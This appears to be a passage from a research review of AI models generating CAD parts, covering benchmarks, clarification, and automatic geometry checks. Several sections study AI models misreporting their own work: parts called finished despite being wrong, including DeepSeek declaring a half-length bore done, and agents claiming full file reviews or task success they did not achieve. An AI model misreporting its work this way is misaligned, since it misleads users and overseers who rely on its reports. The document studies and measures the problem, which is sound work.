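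The ability to revise raised the average score across the four functional tasks from 3.7% for models working in one go to 14.1% for agents, which was still low. The best overall scores were 59.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in one go and 67.7% for GPT-5.4 mini as an agent. Functional tasks make up 40% of the overall score, so it is a poor measure of how well a model would serve a user who only wants a bracket.

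### GPT-6 Astra and other recent models

*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) tested a newer, stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting. The model could run code, search the web and revise its work any number of times. The researchers took their 55 main cases from engineering practice and checked the results themselves.

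| Task | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Name the type of part from its 3D model | 12 | all correct |
| Identify holes, slots and other machined features | 6 | 3 fully correct |
| Build parts from engineering drawings | 8 | all solids valid in 6 cases |
| Build parts and mechanisms from text | 12 | all listed requirements met in 12 cases, all solids valid in 11 |
| Build parts from images | 6 | all solids valid, with errors in detail and scale |
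| Rebuild a finished solid as an editable model | 11 | 4 valid and correct after all ten test edits |

The text results are far better than those of the older models. GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on the researchers' lists for all twelve cases, which included a V8 engine block, a steam engine and a bench vise. But two of the twelve had faults that the lists didn't cover.

One generated design was a robot gripper driven by a motor and gears. All 47 parts were valid solids and the fingers were in the right place, but the small gear on the motor shaft had 0.1 mm of clearance all round and no screw to hold it, so the motor could spin without turning the gear. The other design was an impeller, a bladed wheel, with a gap between the upper part of its main blades and the hub. An engineer would expect a design to include both connections without being asked. A non-expert might discover the gripper's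 fault only after making and assembling the parts.

Drawings were harder, even for a part that the researchers rated as simple. GPT-6 Astra turned the drawing of a general-purpose bracket into a valid solid with largely correct dimensions, but left out two small holes. It got both holes right in two supplementary runs, one without web search and one with most of the dimensions removed from the drawing, so a single good or bad result is little help in predicting the next. In another drawing, the model read an upside-down 6 as a 9 and made a bolt head 9 mm thick instead of 6 mm.

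GPT-6 Astra built three sets of parts from drawings, and only the four-part sliding assembly fit together correctly. The parts of a vise overlapped, and a six-cylinder engine couldn't be assembled because some holes were missing.

Editing the models exposed faults that were not visible in the finished shapes. Six of the eleven rebuilt models were valid enough to test. Zou and colleagues changed ten dimensions in each, one at a time, and 52 of the 60 changes worked. In one of the eight failures, making a housing deeper added material that closed its existing holes.

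GPT-6 Astra's checks on its own work were useful but unreliable. The first saved version of the engine block met 8.3% of the listed requirements, and the last met them all. The gripper went from 41.7% to 100%, even though its gear was still loose. In other tasks, a revision sometimes made the error larger. The process was also slow, taking between 23 minutes and more than three hours for the text cases.

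The study covered 55 cases, mostly with one run each, so it is better evidence of which kinds of error remain than of how common they are. Chen and colleagues tested more systems on the same tasks. As of 24 September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score on their 100 tasks, at 61.0%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 56.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 56.8%. Each score is from the system's better setup, or from its only setup if just one was tested. The scores average partial credit, so they don't measure the share of parts that were usable.

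Crashes had become rare. The 13 systems made 1,300 attempts, of which 393 scored zero. Only 34 of those involved a final error, a missing file or a crash of the scoring program. The rest failed checks on geometry or dimensions, although some of those checks concern how FreeCAD stores the part rather than its shape.

One task asked for an 8 mm thick plate with triangular openings and 86 named dimensions. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 86 right. The better of Claude Opus 5.5's two runs had 12 dimensions that were wrong or that the checker couldn't find, and scored zero.

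The newest models did best when they worked from engineering drawings. Non-experts can rarely use this method, because someone who can supply a fully dimensioned drawing has already done much of the engineering. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 84.7% when it worked from a drawing and 50.9% when it created a part from text. The two groups contain different parts, so the drawings may not explain the whole difference.

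The benchmarks' names are easy to confuse, and their results concern models of different ages:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and Dubey's CADEngBench | 40 parts | Claude Sonnet 4.6, CADCoder and three others |
| Singh and colleagues' CADEngBench | 300 parts to create and 300 to edit, plus a separate test of joints | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and five others |
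| *CAD-bench* | 17 tasks, four of them functional | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others |
| Zhang and colleagues' BenchCAD | code, editing and questions from 17,900 programs | GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others |
| Wang and colleagues' Text2CAD-Bench | 600 described parts | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and others |
| Chen and colleagues' Parametric CAD Bench v3 | 100 FreeCAD tasks | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and others |

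### When the request leaves things out

Unlike a non-expert's request, most of these tasks give all the dimensions. Even descriptions meant to imitate non-experts do this. Wang and colleagues wrote one such set in everyday geometric terms, but a typical example gives the size of a box, the diameter and position of its opening, and the radius of its rounded edges, which people would know to specify only if they already thought like designers.

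Singh and Dubey varied the amount of detail in the prompts. Only 1 of 60 attempts passed with the least detailed prompts, compared with 20 of 60 with the most detailed. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because a vague request has many reasonable answers and only a few of them may count as correct. But a user with a particular housing or shelf in mind also needs a part that matches it.

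GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that stronger models can fill in some missing dimensions, but do so better for a part that stands alone than for one that has to match another. When Zou and colleagues removed all but the overall dimensions from four sets of drawings, the bracket still came out well, presumably because its shape and proportions remained visible. The four parts of the sliding assembly no longer fitted together, as they had when the drawings were complete.

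An assistant can also ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request. *Clarify Before You Draw* presents ProCAD, a system in which one model questions the user and another writes the code. The researchers tested it on 2,469 requests, about half of which were ambiguous. GPT-5-mini made these by deleting important dimensions from complete descriptions or giving one feature two conflicting values. It also answered ProCAD's questions in place of a user.

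| Setup | Invalid outputs | Mean Chamfer distance (× 1,000) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without questions | 14.6% | 7.80 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 asks, then writes the code | 4.8% | 3.10 | 0.09 |
| ProCAD asks, then writes the code | 0.9% | 0.63 | 0.08 |

The means differ much more than the medians, so the questions seem to have prevented very wrong shapes in a minority of cases. The Chamfer distance hardly changes when a hole is misplaced, so it is unclear whether the questions also prevented small errors.

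The researchers repeated the test on 100 descriptions, with real people writing the ambiguous requests and answering the questions. CAD experts then judged how well each exchange had resolved the ambiguity. ProCAD scored 0.79 out of 1, down from 0.93 in the simulated test, and 12.2% of its outputs were invalid. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked the questions and the same model wrote the code, the score was 0.70, down from 0.91 in the simulated test.

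Even these people had an advantage over most users, because they had the complete description and a picture of the part and could look up every answer. The simulated test likewise assumes that users answer any clear question correctly, but a non-expert may not know how thick a bracket has to be.

A benchmark's pass rate doesn't show what share of real users' parts are faulty, because nobody has collected a representative sample of what non-experts ask for, how they respond to a first attempt or which files they decide to print.

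### One shape, two jobs

Questions about dimensions also leave out what the part is for. In *Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning*, Du, Zheng and Zhang (2026) wrote two requests in novice language for each of four STL files, changing the part's purpose but not its shape.

Two requests used the same file, which contained a part with an overhang. In the first, the part was a desk ornament that needed a clean underside. In the second, it had to stay rigid inside a hot parked car. The researchers preferred PLA, a common and easily printed plastic, for the ornament, and heat-resistant polycarbonate for the car. A perfect IoU score would not help in choosing between the materials, because the shape is the same in both requests.

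Du and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the material and print settings, with 24 trials of each. They tested the successful prints for their intended use, for example by heating the car part to 85 °C for half an hour. The language models came from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, which is now old.

| Source of the advice | Printed successfully | Also suited the task |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 9 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
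| Fixed rules based on the geometry, no language model | 12 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Language model with a database of materials | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Language model with the database and measurements of the geometry | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

The database alone made the results worse because the model often left out essential instructions, such as which way up to print the part. The researchers counted incomplete advice as a failure, and 21 of the 96 trials ended for that reason before anything was printed. A user might notice a missing instruction, but four of the nine parts that printed successfully on the language model's advice alone still failed the test for their intended use.

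## How often an assistant calls a wrong part finished

Most benchmarks score the part but not the assistant's message about it. Non-experts rely on that message because "done" may be the only assessment they get before printing. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues and colleagues recorded both the part and the message.

### Thirteen parts and 122 checks

The researchers wrote 13 requests for ordinary mechanical parts. Five were for parts with one main feature, such as a washer or a flange. Six were for parts that combined several features, such as a stepped shaft or a plate with counterbores (wider recesses at the mouths of holes). In the last two, the model had to change existing code, for example to enlarge a bore while keeping the part's volume under a limit.

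Each stated requirement corresponds to at least one of 122 checks. The models wrote code for build123d, a Python library that runs on the Open CASCADE kernel, and the grading software measured the finished solid through the kernel. For every hole, it recorded the radius, the axis, and where the hole began and ended along that axis, so it could distinguish a through hole from a blind one, which stops partway. For a ring of bolt holes, it also checked each hole's distance from the centre and the spacing between holes. Before scoring any model, the researchers confirmed that their own correct version of each part passed every check.

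The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7 Max. (The paper refers to four vendors, but Anthropic makes two of these models.) Each model attempted each part three times in each of three arrangements, for a total of 156 attempts per arrangement.

In the simplest arrangement, the model wrote its code once and got no feedback.

The second was a loop in which software ran the code and returned measurements of the solid, including its outer dimensions, its volume, and the radius, position and length of every cylindrical feature. The software never returned the target values or indicated whether the part was correct, so the model itself had to compare the measurements with the request. The model had four turns to correct its code, plus a final one to confirm the result. If a model sent new code and declared it done in the same message, the software did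 not accept the claim until the model had seen the measurements of that code.

In the third arrangement, one model played three roles. A planner listed the steps, a coder wrote the program, and a checker compared the measurements with the request and decided whether the part was finished. The coder and checker had up to three rounds.

### From 22 wrong parts to 5

The study's two main measures are:

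silent-failure rate = silent failures / all attempts

claim precision = correct parts claimed as finished / all completion claims

In these formulas, a valid but wrong part counts as a silent failure only if the model reported it as finished. The table sorts all 468 attempts by outcome. Some of its counts come from subtracting figures given in the paper.

| Outcome | One answer | Loop with the rule | Team |
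|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed, correct | 98 | 121 | 85 |
| Claimed, valid but wrong (silent failure) | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| Claimed, no valid solid | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Not claimed, correct | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Not claimed, valid but wrong | 0 | 22 | 3 |
| Not claimed, no valid solid | 1 | 8 | 53 |
| Total | 156 | 156 | 156 |

When the models answered once, they claimed completion in 153 of 156 attempts. Of those claims, 98 were correct, a claim precision of 64.1%. Silent failures occurred in 22 of the 156 attempts (14.1%).

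But 33 of the claims came with code that produced no valid solid, a failure the user would probably notice. The other 120 claims came with valid solids, and 22 of these (18.3%) were wrong. This figure is more useful to someone who has a file that opens and has been told the part is finished.

In the loop, silent failures fell to 5 of 156 attempts (3.2%). All 126 completion claims came with a valid solid, but 5 of those parts (4.0%) were wrong. Claim precision therefore rose to 96.0%.

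The loop still ended with more valid but wrong parts than single answers did, 27 compared with 22, probably because some code that would have crashed now produced a solid. The results improved because the models did not call 22 of the 27 finished, though some of those runs may only have used up their turns. This helps a non-expert only if the product makes it obvious that the model has not called the part finished, because an unfinished bracket can look the same as a finished one on the screen.

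The team had a similar claim precision, 95.5%, but finished far fewer parts. It produced no valid solid in 53 of its attempts, which Rodrigues and colleagues attribute to the coder receiving the checker's comments instead of the raw output. The checker also rejected 11 correct parts. The three roles agreed about as well on the dimensions of wrong parts as on those of correct ones, so their agreement did not indicate that a part was correct.

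The reduction from 22 silent failures to 5 is unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers matched attempts by part, model and repetition, 18 silent failures disappeared in the loop and one new one appeared, a split that would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The size of the reduction is less certain, because attempts at the same part tend to fail together and there were only 13 parts. Allowing for this, the researchers put the reduction between 3.8 and 19.2 percentage points. The silent failure rate for single answers could plausibly be from 5.8% to 24.4%.

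### Measurements with and without the rule

The loop both supplied measurements and enforced the rule about claims. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers ran another 156 attempts with the same measurements available but without the rule. A model could then submit new code, declare it done and end the run without seeing the result.

| | Without the rule | With the rule | Strength of the evidence |
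|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failures | 14 of 156 | 5 of 156 | marginal (p = 0.056) |
| Claim precision | 67.6% | 96.0% | very firm (p < 0.000000001) |
| Correct parts | 64.1% | 77.6% | fairly firm (p = 0.013) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the rule had no effect. The rule clearly made completion claims more trustworthy, but the difference in silent failures might be due to chance. Three models had fewer silent failures with the rule, while Qwen had two with it and none without it. The Sonnet and Qwen runs without the rule took place three months after the others, and the Sonnet runs used a different online service, which may have affected the comparison.

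The experiment shows that making measurements available isn't enough. Without the rule, the loop produced correct parts in 64.1% of attempts, the same share as single answers. But the paper's summary goes too far in crediting the rule "rather than" the measurements, because the rule works by making the model see the measurements, and no run had the rule without them.

The researchers had found the problem by accident in their own first version of the loop, which accepted claims about unmeasured code. DeepSeek had 11 silent failures in 39 attempts with that version. It had 2 with the corrected version, although the researchers had also changed another part of the setup.

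The rule is cheap to adopt. A loop attempt used about 4,400 tokens (the word fragments by which providers usually charge), compared with about 950 for a single answer and 5,100 for the team. The rule is also harder to overlook than the written instructions that tsp gave Codex, because the software enforces it.

### A half-finished bore, reported as done

Most of the faults were in internal features, such as missing counterbores, holes of the wrong size or depth, and shaft steps in the wrong place. Of the 31 silent failures across the three arrangements, 19 came from two parts, the counterbored plate and the ambiguous L-shaped bracket. The two editing tasks produced none. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that models are better at changing parts than creating them, though two tasks are little evidence.

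The 8 mm plate with holes only 5 mm deep came from a single answer by Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no measurements to go by. DeepSeek was working in the loop, with the rule in force, when it made the bushing with the half-finished bore, and the measurements it received included the bore's true length. In its last message, DeepSeek wrote that the bore was half the required length and then declared the part done with a confidence of 0.60.

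The rule gives the model the right number but does not ensure that the model acts on it. In this case, the message contained a warning, but a user who looked only for "done" would have missed it. The study did not test whether users, or a machinist later in the process, would catch such faults.

### What a stated confidence is worth

The models had to give a confidence from 0 to 1 with each completion claim. Confidence averaged 0.97 for single answers, although only 64% of the parts were correct. It averaged 0.93 for silent failures across all three arrangements, so high confidence is weak evidence that a part is correct.

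Confidence became more informative in the loop for Haiku and DeepSeek, but not for Qwen. The score used here is how often a randomly chosen correct attempt has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Haiku's score rose from 0.72 to 0.98 and DeepSeek's from 0.65 to 0.83. Qwen's fell from 0.65 to 0.50 because it reported a confidence of 1.0 whether the part was right or wrong. Sonnet made no wrong parts in the loop, so it has no score there.

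The team's scores also rose for Haiku and DeepSeek, but most of the team's failures had no valid solid, so they could be spotted without a confidence rating. Among valid solids, the checker's confidence scored only 0.68, based on seven wrong parts.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found similar overconfidence on 100 programming tasks. Agents reviewed finished code from the same model and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73%, compared with an actual success rate of 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

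Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, reduced the overestimate by up to 15 percentage points. With GPT-5.2 Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad code equally, so it didn't help tell them apart. With the other two models, estimates fell more for bad code, but the difference may have been due to chance. A non-expert might still do better to ask an assistant what is wrong with a part than whether it is right, although Kaddour and colleagues tested only code.

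### Stronger models made fewer silent errors

Rodrigues and colleagues' results did not support their prediction that stronger models would crash much less often than weaker ones but make silent errors nearly as often.

| Model | Correct parts, one answer | Wrong among valid, claimed parts, one answer | Wrong among valid, claimed parts, loop with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14 of 39 | 7 of 19 (37%) | 2 of 23 |
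| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 of 39 | 8 of 26 (31%) | 1 of 25 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 33 of 39 | 3 of 36 (8%) | 2 of 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 of 39 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 0 of 39 |

The two stronger models crashed less often and made fewer silent errors, but about one in ten of the parts that Sonnet called finished after a single answer was wrong. The differences in the last column are too small to rank the models.

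Repeating a request only partly helps a non-expert, who still has to work out which part is right when the results differ. Across all models and arrangements, at least one of three attempts at the same part was correct 81.4% of the time, but all three were correct only 53.8% of the time.

The main results include no OpenAI or Google model, because the researchers had only an incomplete run of GPT-5.5 and left it out. The four models included date from June 2026 or earlier. Judging by GPT-6 Astra's results on Zou and colleagues' text cases, the newest assistants probably make fewer silent errors on parts this simple.

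### Ambiguity, grading errors and tolerances

The L-shaped bracket, for which the grading software accepted a depth of 40 mm but not 48 mm, accounts for 13 of the 31 silent failures. Leaving the bracket out lowers the rates but makes the contrast sharper:

| | All 13 parts | Without the L-bracket |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 22 of 156 (14.1%) | 16 of 144 (11.1%) |
| Loop with the rule | 5 of 156 (3.2%) | 2 of 144 (1.4%) |
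| Team | 4 of 156 (2.6%) | 0 of 144 |

A model that built the 48 mm version arguably made no mistake, but a user who needed 40 mm would still have received a part that didn't fit and been told it was finished.

The researchers also found faults in their own grading software. Its first version did not check hole depth and missed some features on the wrong face. After adding stricter checks, they regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen changed from pass to fail, and none changed the other way. The first version had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that collection, or about a third. The main results use the stricter version, but some passes could still contain errors it doesn't check for.

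The grading software could also be too strict. The engineer among the co-authors judged 81 parts without seeing the software's results. The sample included every valid part the software had failed, plus 25 of the 317 it had passed. The engineer agreed with the software on 67 of the 81. Ten of the 14 disagreements concerned the L-bracket, whose depth the engineer had read as 48 mm.

Among the other parts, the engineer accepted four that the software had rejected, including three that the study had counted as silent failures. Using the engineer's verdicts on these would change the main result from 22 against 5 to 20 against 4. The engineer found no wrong passes outside the L-bracket, but 25 passes are too few to rule out occasional ones. The engineer was a co-author, and an outside expert would have been more convincing.

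The choice of tolerances made little difference to the comparison. Halving every tolerance changed no verdicts. Making every tolerance four times as wide still left 15 of the 22 single-answer failures, so most of these errors were large. Cutting the tolerances to a quarter of their original values raised silent failures to 33 for single answers and 17 for the loop. The loop still did better, but someone who needs a close fit can expect more than 3% of attempts to fail silently.

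All 13 parts are of a familiar kind that probably appears often in the models' training data, and the requests give the dimensions needed. Both make the task easier than designing an unusual bracket from a vague description. The researchers warn that their percentages may not apply to other kinds of parts. The study gives better evidence for requiring measurements before an assistant calls a part finished than for how often a given assistant will be wrong.

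### False completion claims in other work

A model that has never measured a part can sincerely report that it is correct, and better honesty alone would not prevent that error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an automated search for training runs in which a model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. The search flagged 0.46% of runs for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. By contrast, 10% of the parts that Sonnet 4.6 called finished after a single answer were wrong. These rates are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and Anthropic's search counted only clear-cut cases.

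Newer models still misreport their work on long jobs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to review collections of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. Stronger models were no less likely to do this than weaker ones. Smyth and colleagues designed the five tasks to be demanding, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday use. A comparable error in CAD would be an assistant saying it had checked every hole after measuring only some of them.

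Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calculated the share of failed tasks in which the agent claimed success. The share was 45 to 48% for simulated airline and retail customer service, and 75.8% for a group of coding agents running older models such as GPT-4o. By the same measure, Rodrigues and colleagues' models claimed success in 55 of 56 failures when they answered once, and in 5 of 35 failures in the loop with the rule.

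Advani had five language models judge the customer-service conversations afterwards, and none did much better than chance at finding the false claims, partly because they treated confident closing words as evidence of success. In simulated telecom support, where the user could check the result independently, only 3% of failures came with a false claim. That was a single setting with 15 such cases, so something other than the user's ability to check may explain the low figure.

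## Tests of automatic geometry checks

An assistant that has to measure a part before declaring it finished must also compare the measurements with the request. DeepSeek had the actual length of its half-finished bore but still declared the part finished. Software can make this comparison instead if someone first turns the request into conditions that a program can check.

The simplest automatic check tests whether the part can be built, without comparing it to the request. In *CAD-Judge* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025), a model tried again when its output didn't compile. One retry cut invalid outputs from 2.6% to 1.5%. It didn't correct parts that compiled with the wrong shape, and the median Chamfer distance barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62.

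### Three tests for a bracket

In *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS*, Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write tests from the request. Each CADTest is a few lines of Python that query the finished solid through CadQuery and return a pass or fail, with a message explaining why. A part must pass every test in its set.

Suppose the request is for an L-shaped bracket with a 60 × 40 mm base, an 8 mm thick wall that reaches an overall height of 50 mm, and two 5.5 mm holes through the base, 30 mm apart. Three simplified tests might look like this:

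```python
# 1. The bracket is one connected solid
part.solids().size() == 1

# 2. Its overall size is 60 x 40 x 50 mm
box = part.val().BoundingBox()
abs(box.xlen - 60) < 0.1 and abs(box.ylen - 40) < 0.1 and abs(box.zlen - 50) < 0.1

# 3. Two 5.5 mm holes leave four circular edges of radius 2.75 mm
circles = part.edges("%CIRCLE").vals()
sum(abs(c.radius() - 2.75) < 0.05 for c in circles) == 4
```

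A bracket with its holes 28 mm apart passes all three checks. A bracket with a hole that stops halfway through the base also passes them, because a blind hole, like a through hole, has two circular edges, one at its rim and one at its floor.

To find such gaps, Mallis and colleagues borrow a technique from software engineering called mutation analysis, which checks the tests against deliberately faulty versions:

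1. The test-writing model reads the request and drafts a set of tests. It never sees the program for the correct part.
2. Another model does see that program and writes altered versions of it. Each breaks a requirement and comes with a description of the fault, such as "the holes are 28 mm apart instead of 30 mm".
3. Software runs the tests on the correct part, on the altered parts, and on copies of both that it has moved or turned. The correct part should pass every test, and each altered part should fail at least one.
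4. The test-writing model receives the results, including descriptions of the altered parts that passed, and adds or repairs tests. This continues for up to four rounds. The software then discards any test that still rejects the correct part.

For the bracket, the 28 mm version would prompt a fourth test that measures the distance between the hole centres. The half-depth hole could still pass the tests if none of the altered versions had that fault.

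### How many faulty parts the tests reject

The researchers made test sets for 200 parts, each with a detailed request and a vaguer one. The sets contain 5,937 tests, about 15 per request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tests and GPT-4.1 wrote the altered parts used to strengthen them. The researchers then checked the tests on a second group of altered parts that had not been used to strengthen them.

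| Altered parts rejected | Vague requests | Detailed requests |
|---|---|---|
| First-draft tests, new alterations | 55.2% | 64.1% |
| Strengthened tests, new alterations | 73.0% | 78.7% |
| Strengthened tests, alterations used to strengthen them | 93% | 91% |

Even the strengthened tests accepted more than a fifth of the new faulty parts. They might do worse on real errors, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the new alterations, so the tests and the alterations could omit the same kinds of fault. Mallis and colleagues also removed alterations that did not measurably change the part's overlap with the correct shape, which may have excluded some small faults.

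Strengthening the tests requires a correct part, which someone asking for a new bracket doesn't have. An assistant would therefore usually have only first-draft tests, which accepted 36 to 45% of the altered parts. Some drafts also reject correct parts, as about 9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's working tests did in a separate comparison on the vague requests.

The test-writing model has instructions to set tolerances relative to the size of the part, which makes sense when a request gives no dimensions. But on the 150 mm cover from the opening example, a tolerance of 1% of the length would be 1.5 mm, so holes 1 mm out of place would pass.

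Counting features also catches fewer errors than measuring them. *MUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 106 assemblies, found that models can produce the right number of holes or slots but get the diameters, depths or widths wrong.

In another experiment, Mallis and colleagues let a model write a part along with its own tests, and revise both. The model had no correct part to check the tests against. The table shows how many of the resulting parts passed the benchmark's full test set.

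| Feedback to the model | GPT-5.2, detailed | GPT-5.2, vague | Sonnet 4.6, detailed | Sonnet 4.6, vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages only | 48.0% | 69.5% | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Error messages and four images | 48.5% | 69.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Its own tests | 50.0% | 72.0% | 59.0% | 76.5% |
| Its own tests and printed measurements | 51.5% | 70.0% | 62.5% | 81.0% |

On detailed requests, using the tests alone fixed only two to four of 200 parts, or one to two percentage points. Sonnet improved more when its program also printed measurements at intermediate steps. Sonnet also wrote the benchmark's tests, so its own tests may have resembled them, which would inflate its results.

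The tests matched human judgments better than other scores did. Five researchers with CAD experience inspected 125 generated parts in FreeCAD and voted on whether each met its request. An accepted part scored better than a rejected one 85% of the time on the tests, 68% on a vision model's score and 67% on Chamfer distance. Chance would give 50%. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another, so their votes are an imperfect standard.

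### Measurements with a second model as judge

In CADSmith, a system by Barkley and colleagues, Claude Sonnet writes the code and a stronger model, Claude Opus, judges the result without written tests. Opus receives the request, the code, the kernel's measurements and three rendered views. An invalid solid fails automatically, regardless of Opus's verdict.

If the judge rejects a part, another model rewrites the code using the numerical discrepancies and the history of earlier attempts. It can do this up to five times. When the same fault keeps returning, the judge recommends building the shape a different way.

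The researchers tested three versions on 100 requests, for which they had written correct programs by hand.

| Version | Code ran | Median IoU | Mean Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 95% | 0.809 | 28.37 |
| Full system without images | 99% | 0.956 | 18.19 |
| Full system | 100% | 0.963 | 0.74 |

The judge accepted 88 of the 100 parts on the first attempt, so the higher median IoU probably comes more from the planning step and the CadQuery documentation, which the single answers lacked, than from corrections.

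The images mattered most for rare, large errors. The Chamfer distance used here squares each distance, so a few badly wrong shapes dominate the mean. On the 25 most complex parts, removing the images raised the mean from 1.42 to 49.68. Some of the badly wrong shapes had plausible volumes and outer dimensions but the wrong structure. No version used the images without the measurements, so the experiment can't show how much the measurements contributed.

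A frame for a four-rotor drone passed at the first attempt with an IoU of 0.985, despite small gaps between its arms and its hub. CADSmith's kernel report lists faces, edges and corners but not the number of solids. The first bracket test does count solids, so it would have rejected the frame if the gaps separate the arms completely. Mallis and colleagues show a similar fault, in which a test found two solids instead of one and the model then made the pieces overlap.

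### Constraints and the CAD program's own record

CAD programs can also enforce relations between features, such as two circles sharing a centre or two lines staying parallel. The designer sets these constraints, and the program's solver adjusts the geometry to satisfy them. *ReliCAD* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses such constraints both to build parts and to check them.

ReliCAD first turns the request into a list of features, dimensions and relations, and plans the order of construction. A language model then writes commands for the CAD program, including the constraints. As the commands run, the program records whether each constraint took effect, whether it moved anything, and whether later steps still refer to faces and edges that exist.

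The system compares this record with the list, item by item, and uses rendered images to check anything it can't determine from the record. It also tries to trace each fault to its source. It changes one command to correct a wrong dimension, but returns to the list if a requirement is missing.

The main test used GPT-5.5 on 1,000 requests and allowed up to three repairs. As a baseline, the researchers gave OpenAI's Codex the same model and CAD commands, four worked examples and up to three attempts. They also ran ReliCAD with parts of it removed.

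| Version | Valid parts | Mean IoU of valid parts | Repairs per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 0.858 | not reported |
| ReliCAD without the list and plan | 96.1% | 0.843 | 0.69 |
| ReliCAD checking by images only | 92.3% | 0.859 | 0.49 |
| Full ReliCAD | 99.8% | 0.875 | 0.52 |

The full system's lead over Codex is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001). The image-only version made slightly fewer repairs because it overlooked faults. Some of its parts looked plausible but had missing features or wrong dimensions. This version also lacked the full system's ability to trace faults to their source, so its reliance on images may not fully explain its weaker results.

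IoU hardly changes when a hole moves, so these figures are of little use for detecting small errors. Constraints can also miss such errors. The cover's six holes can satisfy constraints that keep them evenly spaced on one circle centred on the plate, even if the circle is the wrong size at 62 mm.

### What images reveal and what they hide

In an image-based check, a vision model compares rendered views of the part with the request. *CRAFT* (Rafi, Jignasu and colleagues, 2026) renders the part from the front, back, left, right, top and bottom. GPT-5.2 then rates its confidence in the part from 0 to 1, and a rating below 0.95 leads to up to three rounds of corrections. Of 468 parts, 80% went through corrections, and about half of those then reached 0.95.

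The corrections helped only with some methods of making the part. The F1 score in the table measures how much of the two surfaces lies close together, and a higher score is better.

| Parts corrected | F1 without image check | F1 with image check |
|---|---|---|
| Built from CRAFT's structured plan | 0.191 | 0.253 |
| Written directly by GPT-5.2 | 0.261 | 0.218 |

The check made the directly written parts worse. A plan that lists each component separately may make it easier to correct one without changing the others, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. The full system's average IoU was only 0.24, so these results concern rough shape more than exact fit.

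Training a model on image judgments has also produced poor results. Zhou and colleagues trained one version of their model on GPT-4o's rankings of rendered parts and another on rankings by measured Chamfer distance. The median Chamfer distance was 18.52 for the first version and 2.29 for the second. This measure favoured the second version, which was trained on it, but that version also produced fewer invalid parts (2.8%, compared with 6.0%).

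Parts from LLMForge, the form-filling system by de Curtò and colleagues, could pass a geometry check without closely matching the request. All 512 meshes exported in the runs with a vision model were watertight, meaning that their surfaces had no gaps. The model Gemma-3-27B produced a mesh for all 97 requests, but the vision model rated how well Gemma's parts matched the requests at only 0.51 out of 1 on average, the lowest score among the four leading models.

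The 100% figure measures only whether the meshes are valid, so a part that counts toward it may still be incorrect. The figure is also weak evidence about the language models, because they only fill in the forms. The software that builds the meshes makes an L-bracket by putting two boxes into one mesh without fusing them, and those meshes also counted as watertight.

LLMForge's feature score has a different weakness, because it compares the model's form with the correct form and ignores the mesh. A hole listed on the form but missing from the mesh would still get full credit. This may matter, since the paper describes cutting holes only in plates.

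The vision model's ratings are also hard to interpret. INTELLECT-3 had the second-highest rating of the seven models, 0.61, although it produced a mesh for only 29% of requests. De Curtò and colleagues take this as a sign that geometry can look plausible but be unsound. But without a mesh there is nothing to render, so the rating may mostly reflect the easier requests.

Images can show defects that overlap scores miss. *RealCADBench* (2026) found that a vision model gave substantially different ratings to systems with similar overlap scores (IoU). Some parts had the right overall shape but lacked thin structures or small interfaces needed for use.

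Small features cover few pixels and need a closer view, while hidden ones need a different view or a cut through the part. *ExpConCAD* (2026) says the usual front, top and right views mostly hide the bottom face, so it gives its vision model two diagonal views instead. CRAFT's six views would show whether a hole comes out on the far side, but they reveal little about how deep a counterbore is and nothing about where a channel runs inside a block.

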